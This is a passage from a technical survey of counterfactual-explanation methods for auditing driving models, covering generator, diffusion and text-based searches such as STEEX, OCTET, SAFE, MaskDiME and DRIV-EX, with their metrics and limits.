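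These findings are compatible with both philosophical positions. Two searches can be identical even if people can read only some of the results and only some of the results are errors. For an audit, it matters both whether people can read the change and whether the model's answer is wrong. If someone erases the brake lights in an image of a red light and the model outputs "go", the change is easy to see and the answer is wrong. Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example does not require the change to be invisible, so the edited image could count as both an adversarial example and a counterfactual. Freiesleben also suggests understanding adversarial examples as small changes to causally irrelevant features that wrongly influence the prediction, which is close to what an auditor of spurious correlations is looking for.

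### Searching a generator's latent code

To obtain readable changes, researchers restrict the search to images that look real. They use a generator, a model trained to turn a list of numbers, the latent code, into a realistic image. Jacob and colleagues write the new objective as

decision loss for M(G(z)) + λ × distance between z and the query's code

where z is a latent code, G(z) is the image that the generator makes from it, and M is the driving model. The decision loss is large while M favours the original decision and shrinks as M comes to favour the other one. The search begins by finding a code from which the generator can reproduce the query. It then adjusts the numbers in the code, generates the new image, runs the driving model on it and uses the result to choose the next adjustment. The weights of both networks stay fixed throughout.

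A code is much shorter than the list of pixels. Changing one number in it might alter the colour of the sky or the brightness of a group of lamps. But no code should produce the faint pattern over 100,000 pixels that flipped the decision above, so the search can no longer return that pattern, however small a change it is.

The method relies on the code reproducing the query well. If the generator blurs a distant traffic light, the driving model may decide differently before the search has changed anything. An auditor should run the model on both the original and the reproduced query to avoid mistaking this effect for the result of an edit.

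A counterfactual search that uses a generator is still the same kind of search as an adversarial attack. Attackers also use generators, because realistic images arouse less suspicion. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that one generator-based counterfactual method and one attack have the same objective if both use the same generator and can change every feature.

The meaning of "smallest" also changes, because the search now measures distance between codes. Suppose changing one number in the code by 1 turns day into night, while dimming the brake lights requires changing another number by 2. If both changes flip the decision, the search returns the night scene, although most people would call the dimmed brake lights the smaller change. The generator's training set these scales without regard to driving decisions.

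### What a generator can hide

Generators often tie several visible features to the same numbers in the code, and researchers call such features entangled. Suppose a generator can dim the traffic light and the brake lights only together, by the same amount. In the two-cue model, the decision flips when both have fallen to 0.4, because 0.4 + 4 × 0.4 − 2 = 0. The counterfactual shows a dimmer traffic light and dimmer brake lights, and a reader cannot tell which change mattered.

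A model with the opposite priorities, which computes 4 × redness + brightness − 2, also flips at exactly 0.4. This generator would therefore give an auditor the same counterfactual for both models, even though at a red light with no car ahead, the first outputs "go" and the second outputs "stop".

Entanglement is a particular danger when searching for spurious correlations. A generator trained on recorded scenes where red lights and braking cars usually appear together may learn to draw them together. The auditor needs images that show one without the other, but these are rare in the recorded scenes.

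The search is also limited to cues that the generator can draw. If a driving model has learned to brake for a smear on the lens, and the generator has never produced smears, no code will remove or alter the smear. The search may then return some other change that flips the decision, in which case the auditor learns something true about the model but misses its fault. Otherwise it will return nothing, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the decision is robust.

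Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, raise a general objection to using a separate model to learn what realistic data look like. That model partly produces the explanation, so the result may look plausible to people without describing how the model under study behaves.

Zablocki's view that counterfactual explanations are faithful needs qualifying, because a flip shows only that the whole change was enough to alter the decision, not that every part of it mattered. Suppose the brake-light model has stopped at a red light behind a braking car. To flip the decision, a generator might dim the brake lights, turn the traffic light green and clear the road. The new image seems to show sensible reasons to go, but the model responded only to the brake lights. The generator turned the traffic light green because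 green lights are typical of the scenes with moving traffic it learned from.

Freiesleben describes the same problem in lending. If a changed application differs from the original in both income and gender, and the bank's model ignores gender, the applicant will still think gender was a cause. The smallest change that flips the decision would leave gender out, because changing it has no effect. Generated images are rarely guaranteed to show the smallest possible change, but an auditor can test for parts that had no effect by undoing each one separately. If the traffic light is changed back to red and the model still outputs "go", the green light played no part in the flip. This test requires a tool that can edit the light without changing anything else, which an entangled generator cannot do.

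Altmeyer and colleagues propose avoiding the separate generator by using only properties of the model under study to judge which inputs fit a decision, so that the counterfactuals are "only as plausible as the model permits". They report that this reconciles plausibility with faithfulness. If a model has learned a distorted picture of what a "go" scene looks like, a faithful counterfactual should look distorted too, and a method that always returns attractive images would conceal the distortion from an auditor.

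### Methods that hold spurious cues fixed

Some researchers prevent counterfactuals from changing spurious cues. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* that such changes are uninformative and make images unrealistic. In their driving example, changing either the shape of a traffic sign or its content could flip a "stop" decision, but they consider only the change in content a useful explanation.

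The method starts from the classifier's internal representation of an image. A second network learns to split this representation into a part that determines the right answer and a part that is only correlated with it. An auxiliary classifier then learns to predict the answer from the correlated part alone. The search for a counterfactual penalizes any change that would alter this auxiliary prediction. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, filters out changes that look like noise.

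This purpose conflicts with an auditor's. If a driving model stops because of a sign's shape and ignores its content, the auditor wants to see an image in which changing the shape flips the decision. A method that penalises such images may instead flip the decision by changing the sign's content, which would make the model look sensible.

Qiao and colleagues provide some evidence of this effect. On photographs of faces, with a classifier that detects smiles, the share of successful flips fell steadily as they raised the weight of the penalty. They infer that many of the flips at low weights came from spurious shortcuts. If they are right, the penalty hid shortcuts that the search would otherwise have revealed. The drop alone does not prove this, because almost any added restriction makes flips harder to achieve. On driving scenes, 99.5% of their counterfactuals flipped the decision, compared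 with 99.9% for the best earlier method. The classifier may have relied little on spurious cues there, or the penalty may have barely restricted the search because its weight was low.

They also show how hard it can be to tell a flaw in the image from a finding about the model. An earlier method, when used to change "young" to "old", added dark patches to some women's chins. Qiao and colleagues trace the patches to a link between beards and age among the men in the data, and treat them as an error to remove. An auditor would first want to know whether the patches affected the classifier's output, since that would mean its output for women partly depends on signs of a beard.

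To separate causes from accompaniments, the method assumes that the two vary independently. This is doubtful in scenes where red lights and braking cars nearly always occur together, and the second network might classify brake lights as causes. The method would then leave wrongly sorted cues free to change and might hold a legitimate cue fixed.

Other researchers use counterfactuals for the opposite purpose, to expose spurious cues. In Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, developers add the counterfactual images to the training data so that the spurious cue no longer predicts the answer. This works only if the search is free to change the cues that need correcting. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared this method with four other ways of correcting biased image classifiers when data are scarce, and found it the most consistently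 effective.

### What one flip establishes

Suppose an auditor lowers the brake-light brightness in the query from 1 to 0.25, leaves everything else unchanged, and the model outputs "go". This proves that the change was sufficient to flip this model's decision in this scene, but we learn less about the road from it. Freiesleben distinguishes explanations of a model from explanations of the process the model is part of. On a real street, a car ahead that releases its brakes usually also starts to move, so the next camera image would differ in more than the brake lights.

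The flip does not show that the cue is necessary, meaning that the decision could not change unless the cue did. To show that, the auditor would have to try every change that leaves the brake lights alone. In the two-cue model, one test is enough. The score is still 2 with the redness turned off completely, so no permitted change in redness can flip the decision. A street scene has far too many features for an auditor to rule out every other change.

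Each part of the smallest change is necessary in a narrower sense, because the rest of the change would not flip the decision without it. The smallest straight-line change lowered redness by 0.18 along with brightness, and undoing the redness reduction alone would bring the score back above 0. The auditor could still have flipped the decision without changing redness, by lowering brightness a little further.

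A flip does not show that the changed cue is the only one the model uses. Several counterfactuals can be equally close to the query but change different cues. Freiesleben, following earlier authors, calls this the Rashomon effect. Researchers have proposed showing several of these counterfactuals or choosing one by its relevance, but Freiesleben regards the question of how to handle them as open.

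A model can depend on a cue that a counterfactual leaves unchanged, as Wachter and colleagues' law-school model illustrates. Once the researchers had restricted race to valid values, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, while those for white students left race unchanged. The change for black students is evidence that race affected the predictions. Someone who saw only the counterfactuals for white students might have wrongly concluded that the model ignored race.

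The same cue can matter in one scene and not in another. In the original query, turning off the redness did not change the decision. In a second scene with equally red traffic lights but fainter brake lights, at 0.4, the score is 1 + 1.6 − 2 = 0.6 and the model stops. Turning off the redness there lowers the score to −0.4, and the model outputs "go". Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions do. To support a claim about how a driving model behaves in general, an auditor therefore needs to test the same edit in many scenes, including scenes where the decision does not flip.

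## Methods that alter driving images

Early visual counterfactuals explained portrait classifiers, for instance by showing how a face would have to change for a model to detect a smile. In 2022, Jacob and colleagues applied the idea to street scenes with a method called STEEX. Two other methods, OCTET and SAFE, followed within about a year. Diffusion-based methods have since produced better images than STEEX and OCTET, but they offer much less control over individual objects than the older methods.

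### Why street scenes are harder than faces

A portrait has one large object in the middle of the image, and the eyes and mouth are always in roughly the same place. A street scene can contain dozens of objects in any arrangement, and the one that matters most may be tiny, such as the lit lamp of a distant traffic light.

Generators built for faces did not work on driving images. The 2021 method DiVE uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and redraws the image from it. Jacob and colleagues found that even on portraits of 256 × 256 pixels, only 45.9% of the redrawn faces passed as the same person. When they trained DiVE on driving images of 512 × 256 pixels, its output was almost uniformly grey.

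Street scenes also offer more possible reasons for a decision than faces do. A smile shows mainly around the mouth and eyes, so a reader knows where to look for the change. Zemni and colleagues point out that a driving decision may depend on many factors at once, including the positions of all other road users. Even with a complete list of the changes that flip the decision, an auditor would still have to work out which ones are relevant. Jacob and colleagues therefore narrowed the search by keeping every object in place and changing only its appearance.

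### STEEX: one code for each class of region

STEEX begins with a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of the query with one of 20 classes, such as road, car or tree. An encoder then summarises the appearance of each class in a separate code. A generator can redraw the scene from the label map and the codes.

The search changes the codes and leaves the label map alone. It looks for the codes that minimise

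decision loss + 0.3 × sum over all classes of (change in the code)²

and takes 100 small steps to do so. Because the label map is fixed, a car keeps its outline and position, but its brake lights can go out. The driving model in these experiments was an action classifier that chose between "move forward" and "stop or slow down". Many of the counterfactuals changed the colour of a traffic light or the brake lights of the car ahead.

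The distance term is needed to keep the result close to the query. When Jacob and colleagues removed it in a test on portraits, the share of counterfactuals that still passed as the same person fell from 96% to 37% for a classifier that judges whether a person looks young. Errors in the label map mattered much less. Replacing the network's maps with hand-labelled ones raised that share from 96.0% to 98.2%.

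An auditor can also restrict the search to chosen classes and leave the codes of all other classes unchanged. Jacob and colleagues call the result a region-targeted counterfactual. In their main example, the unrestricted search changed the decision from "stop" to "move forward" by turning the traffic light green and switching off the brake lights of the car ahead, which left it unclear whether both changes were necessary. A search restricted to traffic lights also changed the decision, so the brake lights did not need to change. Targeted searches also revealed cues that an auditor might not think to test, such as the appearance of buildings.

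The restriction is imperfect because the generator redraws the whole image and never reproduces the query exactly, so regions outside the target can also differ slightly.

### OCTET: objects that can move

STEEX keeps the label map fixed, so it cannot show whether the position of an object mattered. If a model stops because the car ahead is 5 metres away, STEEX cannot produce the natural counterfactual, in which the same car is 20 metres away. STEEX also uses a single code for all cars. If three cars are visible and only one is braking, changing the car code may alter all three, and the auditor can't tell which one the model responded to. Finally, someone has to label thousands of images pixel by pixel to train the networks.

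OCTET removes these limits by describing a scene as 40 "blobs". Each blob has five spatial values (two for the position of its centre and one each for size, aspect ratio and rotation) and a list of numbers for its style, which determines what it looks like. The generator, adapted from an earlier model called BlobGAN, draws the blobs as ellipses on a canvas and turns this into a realistic image. As the generator trained on unlabelled driving images, particular blobs came to represent particular things, such as a car on the right or a stretch of road. A blob whose size is zero or less does not appear, so the search can also add or remove objects.

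The distance between a new scene and the query is

sum over the 40 blobs of (total change in spatial values + total change in style values)

where both totals are sums of absolute changes. As with the two-cue model earlier, adding up the changes without squaring them favours a few larger changes over many small ones. A typical counterfactual should therefore alter a few objects and leave the rest of the street alone. An auditor can also let the search change only the style or only the spatial values. In one of Zemni and colleagues' scenes, the full search showed that the distance to the car in front affected the decision, while the style-only search showed that its brake lights did too.

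#### Recovering the query

Before OCTET can change a scene, it must find blobs that reproduce it. An encoder makes a first guess, and an optimisation then refines the guess by minimising four differences:

- the perceptual difference between the redrawn image and the query;
- the difference between their pixels;
- the difference between the driving model's internal features for the two images;
- the difference between the refined blobs and the encoder's guess.

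The term that compares internal features matters most for an audit because it makes the driving model less likely to change its decision before the search begins. With all four terms, the driving model made the same decision for the redrawn image as for the query in 91.3% of cases. Without the feature term, the rate fell to 73.0%, although standard measures of image quality hardly changed.

Even with the feature term, about one redrawn query in eleven led to a different decision. An auditor should discard these cases or examine them separately. Without the last term, some objects vanished from the redrawn scenes, especially grey cars that blend in with the road.

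Recovering the query takes 85% of the roughly 28 seconds that OCTET needs per image, and searching for a counterfactual takes the other 15%.

#### Targeting one object

To ask about one car, an auditor lets the search change only that car's blob. The blobs are unlabeled, so Zemni and colleagues identified them by removing each one and using a segmentation network to count how many pixels of each kind disappeared. Six of the 40 blobs mostly represented cars. One of these was usually in the middle of the image and another on the right.

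In one scene, the model judged that the car could turn left. Targeting a yellow car showed that moving that car further to the left would have changed the decision. Targeting the road showed that a double line between the lanes would have changed it too. The auditor can also target a blob that is currently invisible, to test whether an additional car would have changed the decision.

The same search can explain models whose output is not a yes-or-no decision. Zemni and colleagues replaced the decision loss with one for a network that marks which parts of the road are driveable, and drew the target output by hand. When the target showed a neighbouring lane as closed, for example, OCTET changed the lane markings. The counterfactuals suggested that the network marks a lane behind a broken white line as driveable, but not one behind a double yellow line.

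### SAFE: a saliency map chooses what to alter

Targeting lets the auditor control which parts of an image are edited, but Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023) argue in *SAFE* that the auditor may choose badly. An auditor who searches only the traffic lights may miss a smaller change to a car that would also alter the model's decision. SAFE instead uses a saliency map of the driving model to select the regions to edit.

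STEEX and OCTET run a new search for each query. SAFE instead trains a generator once, on many images, to turn a scene that leads to one decision into a scene that leads to the other. The generator receives the query, its saliency map and the desired decision, and outputs a new image. During training, a second network classifies whether the image looks real and which decision it belongs to. The generator must also turn the new image back into the query, which discourages unnecessary changes.

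The saliency map enters through a penalty on each pixel:

penalty = size of the change × (1 − saliency)

If a pixel changes by 0.5, the penalty is 0.05 where the saliency is 0.9 and 0.45 where the saliency is 0.1. The generator therefore learns to edit the places that the saliency map marks as important.

With this guidance, SAFE flipped 93.8% of decisions, compared with 55.1% for the unguided generator it was based on. The map evidently helps SAFE find places where a change affects the decision. Samadi and colleagues say that raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 5 produced images closer to the query, but in their own results the average pixel change rose from 0.021 to 0.026, and the flip rate fell to 91.4%.

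Mistakes in the saliency map can carry over to the counterfactual. If the map misses a cue, the penalty discourages the generator from editing it. The edited image will then tend to support the map, whether or not the map is right. Some saliency methods largely trace the edges of objects, so their maps would direct the edits to cars, people and signs whichever model is being audited.

In the main example from Samadi and colleagues, SAFE changed a driving model's decision from "stop" to "go" by fading out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turning a street sign into a green traffic light. They conclude from the location of the changed pixels that the model has learned to focus on relevant features. This reasoning is circular, because SAFE's training penalised changes anywhere else. Undoing the three changes one at a time would give better evidence.

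### Flip rate, realism and closeness

Researchers compare these methods mainly by three measures. One is the flip rate, also called success rate or validity, which is the percentage of counterfactuals for which the driving model gives the desired decision.

Realism is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A network trained to recognise objects describes each image by a list of features. If there were only one feature, the FID would be

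(difference between the two averages)² + (difference between the two standard deviations)²

and the full formula extends this to all the features and the correlations between them. Two identical sets score 0. The FID describes whole sets, so a low value does not guarantee that any particular image is realistic.

Researchers usually use LPIPS to measure how close each counterfactual is to its query image. LPIPS compares the features a neural network extracts from the two images, because these match human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. Two identical images score 0.

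STEEX flipped more than 99.5% of decisions on each of the five classifiers that Jacob and colleagues tested. Its FID on driving scenes was 58.8, compared with 141.6 for Progressive Exaggeration, an earlier method designed for simpler images. On small portraits, STEEX's FID was 10.2 to 11.8.

#### OCTET's trade-off curves

A single flip rate can be misleading because it depends on how strongly the search penalises distance. With a weak penalty, the search can change the scene until almost every decision flips, while a stronger penalty keeps the images close to their queries but causes more searches to fail.

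Zemni and colleagues ran STEEX and two versions of OCTET with several penalty weights for each of four decisions. They plotted realism (FID) against distance from the query image (LPIPS) and labelled each point with its flip rate. The flip rates ranged from 44.1%, for the decision about turning right, to 100%. Both versions of OCTET produced more realistic images than STEEX. The version that changes only style also stayed closer to the query than STEEX did. This is the fairest comparison because neither method can move objects. The full version covered a wider range of LPIPS values because LPIPS is very sensitive to object movement.

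These scores measure the edits themselves poorly, because most of the apparent distance from real photographs comes from redrawing the scene. Zemni and colleagues also calculated the scores for redrawn queries, before any search for a counterfactual. STEEX already had an FID of 60.2 and an LPIPS of 0.435, and OCTET had 53.3 and 0.423. The counterfactuals in the trade-off plots have similar FIDs, between about 54 and 62.

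The same effect complicates Samadi and colleagues' claim that SAFE improves on both methods. They report an FID of 28.45 and an LPIPS of 0.204 for SAFE, compared with about 55 to 61 and 0.42 to 0.45 for the other two, figures they took from the earlier work. But SAFE decides how much to change each pixel, which can leave much of the original photograph intact. Its images were also a quarter of the size, and it explained a different driving model.

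#### What a good score leaves open

A counterfactual can do well on all three measures and still mislead an auditor. For example, if a generator turns the traffic light green as well as switching off the brake lights, the brake-light model looks sensible. But this image would score almost the same as one in which only the brake lights had changed, because a traffic light covers so few pixels.

The measures can't separate the two because none of them compares the altered cue with the cue the model relies on. For an ordinary driving model, nobody knows which cue that is. In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) name this lack of ground truth as a limitation of current methods, including their own.

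Qiao and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, to rate counterfactuals from 1 to 10 on validity, sparsity, closeness and realism. On driving scenes, their method averaged 7.77 and the best competing method averaged 7.86. GPT-4o can detect a distorted car, but it receives only the images, so its ratings can't show what the driving model relies on. Zemni and colleagues took a more direct approach, testing whether people who studied a driving model's counterfactuals could discover a flaw planted in the model.

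### Diffusion models

Since 2022, most new methods have used diffusion models. These methods add noise to the query until the details are gone but the overall scene remains. They then remove the noise in many small steps, each time nudging the image towards the desired decision.

The nudge requires the driving model's output for a half-finished image, which is still noisy. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary classifiers are unreliable on noisy images because they have learned from clean ones. The main methods differ in how they handle this problem.

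DiME, the first of these methods, removes all the remaining noise at every step, runs the classifier on the clean result and then returns to the noisy image. This takes around 1,800 steps per counterfactual. ACE starts with an adversarial attack and passes the altered image through the diffusion model before it reaches the classifier. The diffusion model filters out invisible noise, so the attack can succeed only through changes that remain.

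MaskDiME estimates the clean image in a single step, which is fast but inaccurate. To compensate, it restricts edits to the pixels that most affect the decision, which it recalculates at each step. On driving scenes, it alters only the top 10% of pixels plus a narrow margin around them, and the rest follows the original image. On portraits, MaskDiME was more than 30 times faster than DiME.

Researchers have run several of these methods on street scenes from BDD100K, the driving-image dataset that STEEX used. Guo and colleagues compiled or measured all the scores below except the one for Progressive Exaggeration, which comes from Jacob and colleagues.

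| Method | Year | FID | Split FID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 2020 | 141.6 | – | – |
| STEEX | 2022 | 58.8 | – | 99.5% |
| DiME | 2022 | 7.9 | 11.4 | 90.5% |
| ACE | 2023 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 99.9% |
| TiME | 2024 | 51.5 | 76.2 | 81.8% |
| MaskDiME | 2026 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 100% |

Much of the drop in FID from 58.8 to 1.0 occurs because ACE leaves most of the photograph untouched, so the FID largely compares real pixels with themselves. The split FID corrects for this by comparing the counterfactuals made from one half of the images with the originals in the other half. On BDD-OIA, a related and more difficult collection, this correction raises ACE's score from 2.1 to 22.1 and MaskDiME's from 5.4 to 23.4. The two methods are therefore nearly equal by the split FID, although ACE seems more than twice as good by the ordinary FID.

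Keeping the original pixels still helps an audit, because a generator that never redraws the background can't lose a grey car there. These methods also need no labelled regions. However, they don't represent the scene as objects, so an auditor can't use DiME to move the car on the left or change only the traffic lights. Zemni and colleagues made this point about the early diffusion methods, whose images they found better-looking but harder to control.

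#### Saliency returns

Many newer methods again use a map of important pixels to choose where to edit, as SAFE did. MaskDiME computes such a map at every step. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses a visual explanation to choose the region, then alters it by combining an adversarial attack with a diffusion model. Updating the map as the image changes can correct an early mistake, which SAFE can't do because it uses a single map. An updated map can still miss a cue that has little effect on the decision until something else changes.

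Two methods restrict the edits further. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise at one level throughout and stops as soon as the decision flips. On small portraits, it was about three times as fast as MaskDiME. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) searches a compressed version of the image and weakens the nudge wherever it opposes the changes the generator makes to produce a natural picture. It was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME.

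Both methods keep only the largest connected patch of important pixels and restore the original image around it. This works for changing a smile, which occupies one part of the image. In a street scene, however, the final image could not change both a traffic light and the brake lights of a distant car. If a model stops for either cue, it would keep stopping, and the methods would fail to find a counterfactual. When they did succeed, though, the auditor would have only one region to inspect.

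*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026), written partly by employees of the carmaker Stellantis, avoids a separate search for each image. It trains a network to turn images of one class into images of another, using pairs of similar real images that the classifier puts in different classes. Applied to driving, this would pair each "stop" scene with the most similar "go" scene. The two scenes are likely to differ in both the traffic light and the brake lights, even if the driving model uses only one of them, so the network could learn to change both.

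CounterFlow and the two methods by Zeng and colleagues have not been tested on driving. Their experiments used faces, chest X-rays, animals, handwritten digits and other small pictures. Oueslati and colleagues benchmarked their method on faces. ACE, MaskDiME and the method by Qiao and colleagues have been tested on driving scenes, but only with action classifiers that take a single image as input. A planner often receives several camera views or a series of frames, and an edit must then be consistent across all of them.

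### Editors that follow instructions

Recent image editors have also made it practical to describe the change in words. Gagvani and colleagues run an object detector on the camera image, and a language model uses the detections to propose edits that suit the scene, for example adding a pedestrian only where there is a crossing. An image editor makes each edit, and the planner runs on both the original and the edited image.

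This restores control over individual objects, but it does not search for the smallest change that flips a decision. A person or a language model has to propose each edit, so a cue that nobody suspects will stay untested. Still, each edit tests a specific question, and the result is informative even if the planner's output stays the same. The method can also measure how far a planned path moves, whereas a classifier's decision either flips or does not.

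The main concern with altering driving images is the quality of the edit. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes how researchers addressed this when removing objects from recorded drives. They first considered an existing annotated dataset, but most of its scenes had no single removable object that a planner would give as the reason for its manoeuvre. They therefore took the key object from each planner's written reasoning, located it and tracked it through the frames. People then judged several removal methods, and the researchers used the most reliable one.

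A simulator can change one object and leave the rest of the scene as it was, which no generator guarantees. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses images rendered in the CARLA simulator because its researchers found no dataset of traffic images that were identical except for one feature. But a model trained on real streets may respond differently to synthetic images.

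### What access an auditor needs

The choice of method also depends on what an auditor can obtain.

| Method | Access to the driving model | Region labels for training | Control over the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | gradients | 10,000 labelled images | any class of region |
| OCTET | gradients and internal features | none | any single object |
| SAFE | gradients and decisions | none | none, the saliency map decides |
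| DiME, ACE, MaskDiME | gradients | none | little |
| Instructed editor | outputs only | none | anything one can describe |

Computing the gradients that guide each small step of a search normally requires a copy of the model. Developers have one, as does anyone studying a planner with published weights. An outside auditor who can only submit images and see the model's outputs is limited to instructed edits, simulated scenes or methods such as TiME, which treats the classifier as a black box and guides a diffusion model with text. On BDD100K, TiME had the lowest flip rate in the comparison, at 81.8%, and its images were much less realistic than those of the other diffusion methods.

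These methods also need an image generator. Zemni and colleagues trained OCTET's generator for 17 days on one high-end graphics processor, using images from the same collection as the scenes they wanted to explain. MaskDiME needs no training of its own, but it relies on an existing diffusion model for those driving images. An auditor whose images come from a different camera position or country may have to train a new generator, which would require enough recorded scenes.

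## Methods for text inputs and for general rules

Some planners read a written description of the scene, so there is no image to alter. DRIV-EX, a newer method, searches for changes to the text instead. Another problem is that a counterfactual image explains only a single decision, while developers usually want to know how a model behaves in general. GIFT, also a newer method, turns a collection of counterfactual images into general rules.

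### Why words cannot be nudged

*DRIV-EX* (Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) studies LC-LLM, a planner that other researchers built by training a language model on descriptions of German motorway traffic. Every description follows the same template, which gives the car's speed, acceleration, size and recent positions, then lists the vehicles around it, for example a car 87 metres ahead travelling at 108.90 km/h. The planner writes a short summary of the scene, a decision (keep lane, change left or change right) and the car's position at each of the next four seconds.

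An image search can change pixel values in small steps, but this doesn't work for text because there is no series of words that gradually turns "car" into "truck". A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits from a fixed vocabulary. Trying every combination of tokens would take too long. If a description had 50 tokens that could change, with 100 alternatives for each, there would be 100⁵⁰ possible descriptions.

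The network converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which a search can adjust. But the adjusted embedding usually matches no token, and replacing it with the nearest one that does tends to produce incoherent text. A language model that rewrote the description freely would keep it readable, but nothing would guide it towards a change that flips the decision. An auditor also cannot ask the planner what would have changed its decision, because its training restricts it to writing plans. Cardiel and colleagues cite two studies in which general-purpose language models failed to give valid counterfactuals for their own answers.

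### Finding the direction of the change

DRIV-EX uses gradients to find out how the text should change and a language model to write the new text. Its target is a single token, the one in which the planner announces its decision. The search looks for the description x that minimises

cost(query, x), provided that the target is the planner's most probable token at that point

The cost is low if x reads naturally and stays close in meaning to the query. Targeting one token makes sense only if the planned path then follows the announced decision. The path matched the announced lane change for every counterfactual when the planner was based on the language model Llama3-8B, in 92% of cases with Mistral-7B, and in 90% with Qwen2.5-7B.

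The search starts from a copy of the query's embeddings. Cardiel and colleagues call these soft embeddings, because their values can change freely. In each round, DRIV-EX first projects every soft embedding e onto the vocabulary, which means choosing the token whose embedding v has the highest cosine similarity to it:

similarity = (e · v) / (length of e × length of v)

The planner reads the resulting text, and DRIV-EX computes

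decision loss = −log P(target | text)

which is 3.9 when the planner gives the target a probability of 2%, and 0.7 at 50%. The gradient of this loss shows how to shift each embedding to make the target more likely. Strictly speaking, the gradient applies to the projected tokens, since those are what the planner read. DRIV-EX applies it to the soft embeddings anyway, as if the projection had not taken place. This shortcut is known as a straight-through estimator.

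An invented example with two numbers per embedding shows why the soft embeddings are useful. Suppose "car" is (1, 0), "truck" is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient shifts the soft embedding by (−0.1, 0.15) each round.

| Shifts so far | Soft embedding | Similarity to "car" | Similarity to "truck" | Token the planner reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.60 | car |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.15) | 0.99 | 0.72 | car |
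| 2 | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.94 | 0.84 | car |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.45) | 0.84 | 0.94 | truck |

The first two shifts make no difference to the text. The soft embedding stores them, and the third is enough to change the word.

### Writing the new description

Projection picks each token without regard to its neighbours, so the text often breaks the template. DRIV-EX therefore has a second language model write the whole description again, one token after another. This is the same pretrained model that the planner started from, but without the training in planning, so the two share a vocabulary. At each position it gives every token v a fluency score, which is high if v fits the text so far. DRIV-EX then subtracts two penalties:

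score(v) = fluency(v) − w × r × (distance from v to the projected token)² − w × r′ × (distance from v to the query's token)²

The factors r and r′ bring the distances to the same scale as the fluency scores, and w sets how much the distances count. The token with the highest total goes into the text.

Suppose the model has reached the vehicle type in the template. The query has "car" there, but the projection has produced "trucks", which doesn't fit. The numbers are again invented.

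| Token | Fluency | Penalty for distance from "trucks" | Penalty for distance from "car" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| truck | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| trucks | 1 | 0 | 6 | −5 |

Combining fluency and projection gives "truck", which fits the template and makes the change indicated by the gradient. Fluency alone would have kept "car", and projection alone would have produced a grammatical error.

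The second penalty is one of three restraints that keep the new description close to the query. DRIV-EX also limits the projection to the tokens most similar to the original token, and adds a term to the decision loss that grows as the text moves away from the query. On Llama3, the three restraints together raised the success rate from 52.0% to 61.3%. Limiting the projection alone lowered it from 52.0% to 50.7%.

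Each round yields one candidate description. After the last round, DRIV-EX returns the candidate closest to the query among those that flip the decision. If none does, it returns the one that came nearest to flipping it, so an auditor has to check whether the returned description flips the decision.

### How DRIV-EX compares with other searches

For their main experiment, Cardiel and colleagues chose scenes in which the planner made a safe decision but the recorded driver's manoeuvre was risky. They counted a manoeuvre as risky if it would lead to a collision within four seconds, assuming all vehicles kept their velocity. The task was to find a small change to the description that would make the planner choose the risky manoeuvre.

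A search succeeded if the new text flipped the decision, followed the template exactly with every number inside the range found in the training data, and stayed close in meaning to the query, with a BERTScore of at least 0.95. BERTScore compares two texts using a language model's internal representations of their words. Because all descriptions share a template, even descriptions of two unrelated scenes scored 0.86 on average, while changing one item in a description gave a score of 0.99. The threshold therefore allows a few changes.

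The baselines were existing methods for steering language models. PEZ optimises embeddings and projects them onto tokens. DAB rewrites text under constraints. GCG is an attack designed to make chatbots give forbidden answers. Cardiel and colleagues also adapted PEZ and DAB to the task by adding constraints that keep the text close to the query. The table gives the results on Llama3.

| Method | Decision flips | Valid template | Close meaning | All three |
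|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIV-EX | 64.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 61.3% |
| GCG | 98.7% | 60.0% | 100% | 58.7% |
| PEZ, adapted | 97.3% | 49.3% | 86.7% | 49.3% |
| PEZ | 97.3% | 45.3% | 81.3% | 45.3% |
| DAB, adapted | 46.7% | 100% | 94.7% | 41.3% |
| DAB | 100% | 86.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

PEZ flips almost every decision but breaks the template about half the time. The original DAB usually produces a well-formed description, but often of a different scene. DRIV-EX flips fewer decisions than either, and nearly all of its flips are usable.

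DRIV-EX has a clear lead over the best adapted rival, 61.3% against 49.3%, but not over GCG. The percentages correspond to a set of 75 scenes, so DRIV-EX succeeded in 46 and GCG in 44. However, GCG needed about five times as much computing and did far worse than DRIV-EX on the other language models. With Mistral, DRIV-EX succeeded in 69.4% of scenes, adapted PEZ in 57.1% and GCG in 20.4%. With Qwen2.5, the rates were 34.4%, 30.0% and 13.3%.

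An auditor should not take a failed search as a sign that the planner is robust. DRIV-EX found no flip in more than a third of the Llama3 scenes, although GCG flipped the decision in nearly all of them.

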